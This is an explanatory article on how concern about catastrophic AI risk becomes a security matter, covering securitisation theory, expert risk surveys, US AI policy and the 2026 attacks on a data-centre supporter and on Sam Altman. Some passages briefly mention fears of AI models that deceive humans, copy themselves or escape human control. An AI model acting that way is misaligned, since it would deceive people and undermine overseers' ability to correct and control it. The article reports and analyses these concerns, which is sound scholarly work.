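# Securitisation of AI: how expert concern about catastrophic risk is absorbed into threat and counterterrorism frameworks

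## What securitisation means

Securitisation, a term from the study of international relations, is the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies measures outside normal politics. The term has become relevant to artificial intelligence because police documents about extremism mention a belief that many AI researchers hold, which is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, a permanent loss of human control, or extinction. One of these documents, a New York police intelligence assessment that journalists reported in May 2026, uses the label "anti-tech violent extremism" and discusses fear of AI. Security scholars have argued since the 1990s about how issues come to appear in such documents and what changes once they do.

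### The Copenhagen School model

The theory grew out of work by the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver and the British scholar Barry Buzan at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, hence the name Copenhagen School. In the 1980s many reformers wanted governments to treat pollution, poverty and migration as security matters alongside military threats. They assumed that more security is better. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), instead asked what a government does when it uses the word "security".

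Wæver drew on the philosophy of language. Some utterances are acts, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise." In the same way, Wæver argued, a state representative who calls a development a matter of security claims a special right to use any means necessary to block it. The government can then change the rules while people are pressing it for change.

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned this into a working model in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A *securitising actor*, usually a political leader or senior official, claims that a *referent object*, the thing said to need protection, faces an *existential threat* and will not survive without immediate action. If the *audience* for this claim accepts it, *exceptional measures* become possible, such as secrecy, suspended legal limits and powers that nobody would grant for an ordinary problem. Critical Legal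 Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) stresses the danger that the response becomes excessive and escapes legal and political control.

LibreTexts' *The Basics of Securitisation Theory*, a teaching text, lists five sectors in which theorists look for referent objects: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. In the military sector the object is still the state. In the societal sector it is a group's identity, and in the environmental sector it may be an ecosystem or an endangered species. When the referent object is humanity as a whole, scholars speak of macrosecuritisation.

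Who or what counts as a threat depends on which referent object the speaker picks. If it is humanity, advanced AI can be the threat, and the researchers who worry about it raise the alarm. If it is an industry or a nation's technological lead, people who want to stop the technology can themselves become the threat, though they may hold the same opinion about AI as those researchers.

The 1998 book also places issues on a scale. The state takes no interest in a *non-politicised* issue, and nobody debates it in public. A *politicised* issue is part of ordinary policy, so legislatures argue over it, ministries spend money on it, and the people involved expect to bargain. Once an issue is *securitised*, those in charge treat it as an emergency and may break rules that would otherwise bind them. *Desecuritisation* moves an issue from emergency treatment back to ordinary political argument.

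A speaker who calls something a threat makes a *securitising move*. In the Copenhagen position, as Léonard and Kaunert summarise it in *Reconceptualizing audience securitization theory*, the issue becomes securitised only when the audience accepts that move, so alarming speeches alone are weak evidence of securitisation. Stritzel (2007) points out that the theory also rests on three facilitating conditions, which help a move succeed: the claim follows the familiar plot of security talk, with a danger, a point of no return and a way out; the speaker holds a position of authority; and the alleged threat has features that people already find frightening, such as tanks near a border.

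Wæver's own example of failure is Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades the communist governments had met demands for change by declaring that order itself was at stake, backed in the last resort by a friendly power's tanks. Wæver argues that this stopped working because the ruling elites had lost confidence in their own account of the world. When the crisis came, no one was willing to call the others to order. Western détente policy had gradually contributed to this. Politicians such as Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, tried to remove the threats that Eastern regimes could cite as excuses, so that disputes could return to negotiation. Wæver called this aim "less security, more politics!"

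Migration illustrates the whole model. A politician (the actor) tells voters (the audience) that immigration endangers national identity or public safety (the referent objects). The politician then asks for powers, such as detention without the usual hearings, that the same voters would refuse in a debate about labour shortages. Lahav (2013) traces how such claims took hold in the rich democracies. During the 1990s, anxieties about identity and quality of life combined with a fear of immigrants as a physical danger, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 then strengthened the link between immigration, crime and security. Desecuritisation would mean debating migration as a matter of jobs, housing and family law again.

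### Context, and the routine work of police

Wæver's early version of securitisation theory gave the speaker most of the power. Thierry Balzacq, a Belgian political scientist, shifts some of that power away from the speaker. His theory assumes that the audience is central, that what an actor can do depends on the context and also shapes it, and that a *dispositif* structures the outcome. *Dispositif*, a French term from Michel Foucault, refers to the whole arrangement of institutions, laws, tools and habits through which officials do security work.

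A researcher therefore has to read the minister's speech closely and also find out what the listeners already feared, what had happened the week before, and which offices were ready to act. People may ignore a warning about violent extremists in a quiet year and accept the same warning after an attack. For this reason, Balzacq adds process-tracing (reconstructing the chain of events and decisions) and ethnographic fieldwork to the analysis of texts.

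Scholars around the French sociologist Didier Bigo, whom others call the Paris School, moved further from the focus on dramatic speech. Balzacq and colleagues (2010), in a joint statement of this position, agree with Wæver that people construct security. But they object that the Copenhagen account pays too much attention to leaders, speech and the moment of exception, and so tends to treat only governments, parliaments and opposition movements as the people who matter. Croft, in *European non-traditional security theory*, treats the work of Bigo and Jef Huysmans as a theory in its own right, "insecuritization" theory.

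Its central figures are police officers, intelligence analysts, border guards and the specialists who run their databases. openDemocracy's *Global preventive security and its unbearable lightness* describes them as transnational guilds of professionals who manage unease. They sort people into categories, share files and compile lists without anyone having to announce an emergency. Huysmans uses the example of European asylum policy, where he finds that earlier policies gradually shape later ones, with no single moment of decision. Bigo describes a politics that casts suspicion on whole categories of people and ends in "lists of persons of interest". He has also long argued that these professionals use the legitimacy they earn against terrorists and spies to pursue other targets, including political activists.

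The Paris account fits police documents better. An intelligence assessment normally circulates among officials, with no public audience or legislative vote, so on a strict Copenhagen reading it barely counts as a securitising move. On Bigo's reading, the category the analysts create is already part of the securitisation, because other officers will use it to sort people.

If routine practice is enough for securitisation, though, almost anything an intelligence unit does counts, and the word no longer implies a departure from normal politics. Evidence that a label changed what officers did is far more useful than the label alone.

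### Threats and risks

Both schools mostly have in mind dangers posed by somebody. Olaf Corry (2012) argued that officials also treat dangers as conditions to manage, which he called *riskification*. For example, a government wants to defeat an invader, but it manages floods by raising dykes and restricting building on low ground, and accepts that the risk will remain.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the distinction to American statements about AI. They use a later version by Rhinard and colleagues (2024), which sets threat and risk beside ordinary politics:

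| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct, existential harm to something people value | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something people can measure, adapt and govern |
| What the speaker wants | Defence against an outside danger | Better governance and more resilience | The most benefit, through trade-offs with other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution, including safety margins | Compromise |

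Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat an identifiable adversary, explicit talk of threats and an urgent call to act as signs of threat language. They treat references to underlying causes, everyday dangers and familiar forms of regulation as signs of risk language. A single document can contain both.

Wæver had met the same problem in the environmental debates of the late 1980s. Campaigners liked the phrase "environmental security" because it mobilises people, and Buzan granted that the security label signals danger and priority very effectively. Wæver still thought the label was a mistake, because security practice had developed around contests of will, in which one state tries to override another, while most environmental damage is unintentional. He conceded that this makes the damage no less serious, but he worried that the vocabulary implies attack and defence, with the state as the defender,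 which suits pollution badly.

Catastrophic AI risk doesn't fit neatly into either of the two columns. Much of the concern is about accidents, poor design and haste, which is the language of risk. But the fear of a system that resists human control involves something like an opposing will, and the claim that AI could cause extinction is existential. A police threat assessment has less room for this ambiguity. It judges who may cause harm, how, and how probably, so its writers need people or groups to write about. When they take up concern about AI, they are likely to ask which of the people who are worried might turn violent, and to leave the question of how to make the technology safe to another office.

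### Objections to the theory

The audience's role is the most problematic part of the theory. In the 1998 book, an actor first argues that a threat is urgent, and a "significant audience" then becomes convinced. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article on how repeated ambiguous phrases can securitise an issue, shows why the second step fits badly with the idea of security as a speech act. The philosopher J. L. Austin separated what a speaker does *in* saying something, such as promising, from what a speaker brings about *by* saying it, such as persuading. A promise is still a promise if it persuades nobody. If security works the same way, it is hard to see why an audience must agree. Requiring agreement would mean that the utterance alone is not the act.

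It is also unclear who the audience is. It might be the public, a legislature, a court or other officials, and these groups can disagree. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* cites Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), who warn that scholars will struggle to judge rival explanations of a case as long as they leave the audience unspecified. *Agents without agency*, a review of 32 empirical studies, proposes treating the audience as an active participant that can alter the claim and the outcome. That seems right, but it makes the theory more laborious to use, because a researcher has to name the audience for each measure and find evidence of what it accepted. Officers' use of a category in their reports, for example, is not evidence of the public's view of it.

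"Exceptional" is just as hard to define. A wiretap that would cause a scandal in one country is routine in another. In *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, Floyd objects that scholars have been setting the test of success themselves, when a theory about how people construct security should leave that to practitioners. By her test, securitisation succeeds when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response; the same actor, or someone acting on that actor's instructions, changes behaviour; and the actor justifies the change by pointing to the threat. Floyd drops the requirement that an audience approve.

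Floyd's version is much easier to apply to a police force. A department meets her test if it names a group as a threat, assigns officers to watch it and gives the threat as its reason, even if every step is lawful and routine. But the original theory was compelling because it claimed that something drastic happens when politics gives way to emergency, and Floyd's test does not show whether that has happened. This difference matters a great deal in cases involving lawful speech, so it is worth recording both what officials changed and whether the change exceeded their normal powers.

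Some critics doubt that this is a theory at all. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, argues that securitisation describes a process without fully explaining what causes it, and neglects how one side's rhetoric wins out over another's. The criticism is fair with regard to prediction, since the model cannot be used to predict which warnings about AI will catch on. Another post, in Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum*, says that the theory began with the study of how people in 1980s Eastern Europe contested security, and served as a tool for contesting it. On that view, the theory came with a political preference for treating religion as religion and the environment as the environment, rather than as security issues. Because emergencies do happen, a reader may accept the theory's description of the process but reject this preference.

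According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, to call an issue securitised is to say that someone persuasively portrayed it as a threat to survival, whether or not it is one. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* quotes a similar view, that security is "a quality, not of threats but of their handling". This is the usual reply to the first objection outsiders raise, that describing threats as constructed denies they are real. So a person can believe that AI might cause human extinction and still think emergency powers are the wrong response. A person can also accept that someone attacked an AI company, and that the police were right to investigate, while objecting to a category that includes peaceful critics.

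The reply is logically valid, but it also means that the theory cannot settle whether an emergency response to a danger is justified, because the theory sets aside whether the danger is real. That judgement requires evidence about the danger and separate criteria for assessing the response.

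## How AI came to be treated as a security matter

People use the word "threat" for three different claims about AI. Researchers warn that AI endangers humanity. Defence commissions and some technologists warn that losing the AI race would endanger the country. Some police and intelligence officials warn that opponents of AI endanger the country.

| Claim | Who makes it | What they want to protect | Whom they must convince | What they ask for |
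|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI endangers humanity | AI researchers, some heads of AI companies | Humanity | Governments and publics in several countries at once | Safety research, testing, international rules, slower development |
| Losing the AI race endangers the nation | Security commissions, defence bodies, some technologists | The nation, sometimes "the free world" | Legislators, the president, voters | Public money, export controls, secrecy, military use of AI |
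| Opponents of AI endanger the country | Police and intelligence analysts, some politicians | AI companies, data centres, the national lead | Other officials, at first | Monitoring and investigation |

An executive may hold two of these views at once, believing both that AI could kill everyone and that his own country had better build it first. But the remedies conflict, because many of those who fear for humanity want slower development, which people who fear losing the race want to prevent.

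### How many experts expect a catastrophe

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statement as threat language on behalf of humanity, because it mentions extinction, calls for urgent action and puts AI beside nuclear war. That classification is debatable, because the statement names no adversary, requests no emergency powers, and uses the words "mitigating" and "risk", which officials also use about floods.

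Chinese experts have also warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from the US and China. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive humans or copy themselves. The committee's list of the main security risks of generative AI also includes content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, so "AI security" there includes protecting a political regime.

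Statements and signatures show that prominent people hold a view, but not how common it is, and Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for people who acknowledged extreme risks. Katja Grace and colleagues came closer to measuring this in their 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

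The most detailed recent evidence on the views of specialists in AI risk comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study run by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel of 272 experts from 37 countries began in September 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds by November.

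The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, with each expert rating only those in areas they knew. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years up to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

The panel on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level if governments and companies carry on as they are. Dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to deceive people or help design weapons, ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by the deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. When the experts assumed that governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the dangers, both figures fell to 12%, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

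The study's percentages don't separate a $100 billion loss from extinction. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The panel may also lean towards worry because some members volunteered, and only 163 of the 826 people whom the team could track from invitation to response completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading 18 separate risks as a high chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. They didn't ask about that combined probability, and the risks probably overlap.

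So the study is good evidence that specialists take catastrophe seriously, and weaker evidence about how probable it is. The panel gave the main responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. In its summary of the results, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* recommends stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. Aviation and medicine already have such controls and rules, so the recommendations stay close to ordinary politics.

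The University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), begins by calling AI "a severe threat to national security", the financial sector and the information technology sector. The experts had rated those sectors as especially vulnerable, but the paper is mostly about ranking risks and assigning responsibility for them. A journalist who read only the first line of the release would have thought the story was about national security.

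Some of the warnings in 2026 were about the speed of AI development, including a July open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* and a September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that. Amodei had told the US Senate in 2023 that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards might threaten all of humanity. His warning carries weight because he runs one of the companies that would have to slow down, but this also gives him an interest in how any slowdown works.

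### Why humanity is hard to defend

Researchers who speak for humanity face a problem that Buzan and Wæver (2009) described in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, before the current worry about AI. In their theory, most security politics happens at a middle level, among states and other groups of comparable size. One reason is that such groups can easily cast one another as threats, whereas a speaker who wants to protect individuals or the whole world struggles to find an audience. Another is that a nation has a clear outsider to define itself against, which humanity lacks unless AI is counted as one.

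Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritisation for security claims made above the level of individual states and nations. Such a claim concerns a very large danger, and it groups many smaller security claims under it and gives them a common direction. The Cold War is the usual example, since governments on each side treated local wars, spy scandals and trade disputes as parts of a single struggle over how the world should live. If AI became a danger of this kind, governments would fit their separate worries about cyberattacks, biological weapons and runaway systems into one effort to protect humankind.

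Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why such efforts tend to fail. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his dissertation, in which he argues that the decision falls to the great powers because no world authority can speak and act for humanity. Inside each power, people who want to protect humankind compete with people who want to protect the nation. The outcome depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each camp has over the state, and what leaders believe about the threats they face. When those conditions favour the national camp, leaders fear rival powers more than the shared danger.

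Sears examined three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. This is a small sample, and the AI case had barely begun when Sears wrote. The biological weapons case also shows that states acting in their own interest can benefit everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states dismantled their biological weapons programmes for national reasons before they negotiated the convention. The United States gave up its programme because it feared that the weapons would spread to its adversaries, and this lowered the risk of biological attack for the whole world.

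Other scholars have asked whether putting humanity first would be an improvement. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but they ask in their subtitle whether existential security would mean "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". The worry is reasonable, because a government or agency that claims to act for all of humankind has a very large mandate and there is no outside group to object.

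Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, examines nuclear weapons and places more of the blame on identity. Nuclear states keep their arsenals partly because the weapons have become part of how they see themselves. If a lead in AI likewise becomes part of what it means to be a great power, evidence about the danger will not be enough to change policy. Lewis-Jones proposes repairing relations between the great powers, which is slow and which AI researchers can do little to influence.

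### The national claim in American politics

In Washington, the treatment of AI as a national security matter largely came before the claim that AI threatens humanity. In February 2019, four years before the extinction statement, Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI with a section on protecting the American advantage. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, published its interim report the same year.

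Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells have made the most careful attempt to measure this language. They chose 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization". Then they counted how often each code occurred, noted which codes appeared together, and read the passages where the main ones did.

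The emphasis of government texts varied with the institution that wrote them. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation made up 20.3% of coded passages and militarisation 1.6%. In the security commission's report, regulation made up 3.3% and militarisation 10.7%, and the researchers counted 696 references to China. In a report on AI and national security from the Congressional Research Service, which briefs legislators, militarisation made up 43.7%. A 2024 speech by the secretary of state contained no security language.

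Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suspected that the party in power mattered too, since most of the threat-based texts came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they concluded they had too few texts to tell. Trump's 2020 executive order on federal agencies' use of AI contained more risk language than a partisan divide would suggest.

Scientists mostly wrote about protecting humanity as a whole. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that includes leading Chinese and Western researchers, warned of a possible catastrophe and called for prudent international governance. Some texts in this group put the nation first. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, wanted to protect the "free world" from rivals such as China. Project 2025, a political agenda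 from conservative think tanks, took a similar view of China.

These findings have clear limits. Twenty-five texts, all American and none later than 2024, cannot represent a national debate. The researchers chose the texts themselves, and their employer, the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, funded the work. Most importantly, the counts show who made securitising moves and in what terms, but not whether an audience accepted those moves, which has to be judged from what governments did.

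The claim that AI threatens humanity as a whole had its strongest government support in 2023. In November the United States, China and more than twenty other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain, which said that many risks from AI are "inherently international in nature". Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute. According to Wasil and Durgin, the American institute planned to lead an "inclusive, international network on the science of AI safety". Several countries then agreed to form the network, but China was not a member.

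In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department presented the change as a defence of American companies against burdensome rules, but also told the centre to assess rival countries' AI systems. The new names are weak evidence of a change in the work, though. The British institute has continued to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, so the renaming changed how work on catastrophic risk is described more than the work itself.

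The race argument probably did more than the new names to make AI a security matter. The argument is that advanced AI will give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage and that a rival is close behind, so any rule that slows development at home endangers the nation by handing the rival that advantage. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

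The race argument depends heavily on its first premise, because if advanced AI is as hard to control as many of its makers fear, the country that builds it first may also be the first to have an accident. A government can also make the race argument by appealing to the good of humanity. China's Global AI Governance Initiative says that no country should be left behind and that developers should share AI technology openly. This may be sincere, but it also suits China, whose access to advanced American chips is restricted.

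On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Apart from the title, these are terms from corporate governance, and none of the measures suspends ordinary law. A few days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, whom a Gizmodo headline described as the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

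Clayton's appointment fits a securitisation account better than the accord does. When an intelligence chief takes over a policy, the people around him bring their habits, including secrecy and a search for adversaries. Bigo would expect those habits to matter more than any speech. But the appointment was only days old in early October 2026, and an office with an alarming name may do little. Better evidence will come from what powers the force receives and whom it investigates.

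### What technical authority adds

Computer security went through a similar change a generation earlier. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) traced how a technical subject, concerned with bugs and intruders, became "cyber security", which presidents took up. They define the new field as computer security plus securitisation. In 1991 an American expert board warned that a future terrorist "may be able to do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb", and complained that few people outside the profession understood the danger.

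According to Hansen and Nissenbaum, the argument works by linking a network to things that people value. Hardly anyone would accept emergency measures just to protect a network, so experts explained that a broken network would stop the trains, the power supply and the banks. The thing to protect then became society or the state.

One typical pattern is *hypersecuritisation*, in which a speaker describes a chain of disasters, each setting off the next, though nothing on that scale has ever happened. Officials had no such case to cite, so they compared the threat to a past attack and spoke of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". The lack of precedent makes the warning easy to dismiss as exaggeration but also risky to ignore, because nobody can prove that the disaster is impossible.

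A second pattern is *everyday security practice*, in which officials link the large scenario to something the listener has already experienced, such as a computer virus, and ask for their help keeping the network safe. The third is *technification*, in which speakers present the problem as one that only specialists can understand or solve. This makes the claim look neutral, so voters find it easier to accept, and it gives specialists the authority to say what counts as a threat.

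Warnings about AI have all of these features. No AI catastrophe has happened on the scale researchers describe, so they compare AI with nuclear weapons. Most people have used a chatbot that made things up, so they can relate the larger scenario to something they have experienced. Most voters cannot judge whether a model might escape human control, so they must rely on people who study models, many of whom work for the companies that build them.

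AI specialists disagree in public, often bitterly, about whether the danger is real. This weakens the authority of those who warn of it and lets politicians choose the experts who suit them. When a researcher reports that a model helps with cyberattacks, meaning it as a reason for caution, an official can use the same finding to argue that the country needs the best such model before anyone else has one. The researcher's expertise supports the claim about what the model can do, but has no bearing on whether the country needs to get ahead of its rivals.

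In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that AI specialists now decide how much danger the public should accept, rather than only giving evidence. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should only measure the risk, and elected institutions should decide whether it is tolerable.

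Starr also separated the chance that any one person will die in a given year from the chance that a single event will kill many people. He thought democracies weigh both, while autocracies and military organisations give too much weight to the second. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

This choice strongly affects how serious the Delphi figures appear. A 10% chance of a million deaths within five years averages 20,000 deaths a year worldwide, or between two and three per million people, which is far below Starr's limit. Yet Saeri and colleagues say that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Both judgements can be right, because mass death destroys institutions and families in a way that scattered deaths do not, and a catastrophe could kill far more than a million people.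 But how much extra weight a society gives to mass death is a value judgement, which a panel of AI experts has no special authority to make.

### Whether security language helps those who warn

Researchers who want governments to act have good reasons to use the language of national security. Defence and intelligence agencies have money, staff and the attention of presidents, and one government can act much sooner than an international conference can agree. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe how a national measure can also make every other country a little safer. For example, a government that fears biological terrorism may require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and may tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

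Rivalry between states can sometimes protect against other threats too. If Washington makes AI companies guard their model weights, the files that contain a trained system, to stop China from copying them, the same security measures also keep the files from terrorists and criminals. States also share an interest in keeping their monopoly on force, which a system that nobody controls would threaten. On this view, researchers achieve more by persuading a general that runaway AI is a national danger than by publishing another open letter.

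One argument against treating AI as a security matter is that a state that does so will probably also want to use it as a weapon, and will spend more to stay ahead. Its rivals will do the same, with less caution and less willingness to make agreements. In the most extreme scenario that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider, a country bombs its rival's data centres because it believes the rival is about to build a transformative system. The Delphi panel also took racing very seriously, and gave competitive dynamics the same expected severity as dangerous capabilities.

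Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether an AI system is safe. A programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would presumably classify much of the work that academics and journalists now examine. People who warn about AI risks would then depend on insiders for information, and those insiders could lose their careers by speaking.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this damage has already begun. They say AI companies and safety organisations invoke an arms race and speculative existential risks to speed military adoption of AI, and redefine terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" so loosely that unreliable systems pass. In their view, this leaves the armed forces less protected than they would have been under older engineering standards, with faults that adversaries can exploit. The engineering argument is persuasive whatever one's view of extinction risk, because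 a model that fails unpredictably is a poor component for a weapon.

Their account of motives is less convincing. They treat fear of extinction and enthusiasm for the AI race as parts of one campaign, which is fair for someone like Aschenbrenner but doesn't describe the Chinese and Western scientists who jointly asked for "clear red lines" and for the shutdown of any system that crosses them. Those scientists want development to stop at certain points, which no supporter of an arms race would accept.

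Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the result depends more on how a speaker describes the threat, and what measures follow, than on whether the speaker wants to protect the nation or humanity. That seems right. Security language tends to help those who warn about AI when the danger is something AI can do, such as help make a pathogen, because the remedy is to control the AI. It tends not to help them when the danger is another country's progress, because the remedy is then to build more AI sooner.

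Much of what researchers ask for can be justified without security language. Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and testing, and drug companies and aircraft makers have similar duties without a declared emergency. Registration and government control of every system above a certain capability would be harder to win through ordinary politics, so advocates are most tempted to speak of national survival when arguing for those measures.

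Researchers who call AI a security matter risk their own position, because they can't control who will use the word "security" next or what they will use it to protect. American atomic scientists came under suspicion after 1945, when they argued for international control of the weapon they had built. Some officials now view opponents of AI with similar suspicion.

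## Violence against AI companies and data centres, and whether warnings of catastrophe feed it

Officials who are suspicious of AI's opponents can point to real attacks. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis politician who had backed a data centre, and four days later a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Neither attack injured anyone. The man police arrested for the firebombing was carrying a document about human extinction, which raises the question of whether warnings like those of AI researchers encourage violence.

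Some security analysts had expected violence of this kind. In September 2025, the consultancy RANE forecast in *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025) that AI was very likely to feed existing extremist ideologies and give rise to new ones, although AI infrastructure had until then faced only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks. In November, The Soufan Center (2025), an extremism research organisation, also thought a new strand of violence could emerge, and named worries about jobs and quality of life among the likely causes.

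### The attacks of April 2026

An attacker fired at the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson's home shortly before one in the morning on 6 April, while Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), a Brazilian news report from late October. Residents had objected to the project over water use, electricity and pollution, but Gibson had publicly supported it. The police called the shooting a targeted attack and the FBI joined the investigation, but Exame found no record of an arrest.

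The note is the only public evidence of motive. It fits a local dispute over land and water, and nothing in it suggests that the attacker feared advanced AI.

Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, travelled to San Francisco and threw an incendiary device at the gate of Altman's home before dawn on 10 April, starting a fire there. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

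California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder, attempted arson and other offences. They accuse him of trying to kill Altman and a security guard, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to HNGN's *Man Charged With Attempted Arson and Murder After Throwing Incendiary Device* (2026), and officials said they were considering whether to treat the attack as domestic terrorism. Federal prosecutors brought separate charges over the device and the damage to property. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty in both cases.

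Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026), which draws on the federal complaint, gives the fullest description of Moreno-Gama's writings. The document he was carrying had three parts. In the first, titled "Your Last Warning", he called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors and listed names and addresses. He also discussed AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". The last part was a letter telling Altman to redeem himself if he survived.

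Before the attack, Moreno-Gama had argued in a Substack newsletter that AI might lead to human extinction. On Instagram he called himself "butlerian_jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that he also took inspiration from Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. Months before the attack, Moreno-Gama reportedly spoke in a podcast interview of "Luigi'ing" CEOs. He may have learned from AI researchers that the technology could end humanity, but the idea of shooting or burning a chief executive was already circulating for reasons unrelated to AI.

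Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a moving car near Altman's house. According to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm. Negligent discharge suggests carelessness more than an attack, so on this evidence the incident shouldn't be counted as anti-AI violence.

### Lubrano's account of anti-technology extremism

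Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, wrote the first book-length academic study of anti-technology extremism, *Stop the Machines*. He uses the term for ideologies that ultimately aim to eradicate technology. Their followers see technology as a "mega-machine", a single system in which every part supports the others and people are only cogs. Reform has little appeal to someone with this view, because a safer part would still help keep the system running.

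Lubrano finds this view in three older movements. Insurrectionary anarchists see technology as a means for states and companies to dominate people. Eco-extremists attack technology in defence of wild nature. Eco-fascists combine concern for nature with racism and authoritarian politics. Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, influenced all three. His bombing campaign ran from 1978 until his arrest in 1996. At a panel in Washington in July 2026, Lubrano compared Kaczynski's place in anti-technology extremism to Marx's in communism.

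He also distinguishes three kinds of grievance. A *material* grievance is about livelihood, such as a lost job or widening inequality. An *ontological* grievance is about what it means to be a person, such as alienation or the feeling that machines have taken over one's decisions. An *existential* grievance is the belief that technology threatens humanity, nature or civilisation. AI can provoke all three, which helps explain why it has become a prominent target.

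According to Lubrano, attackers have long targeted both people and infrastructure. Attacks on executives and researchers draw attention to the cause. Attacks on power supplies, data centres and research centres are more strategic, because people who believe in the mega-machine hope that the loss of a crucial part will bring down the rest.

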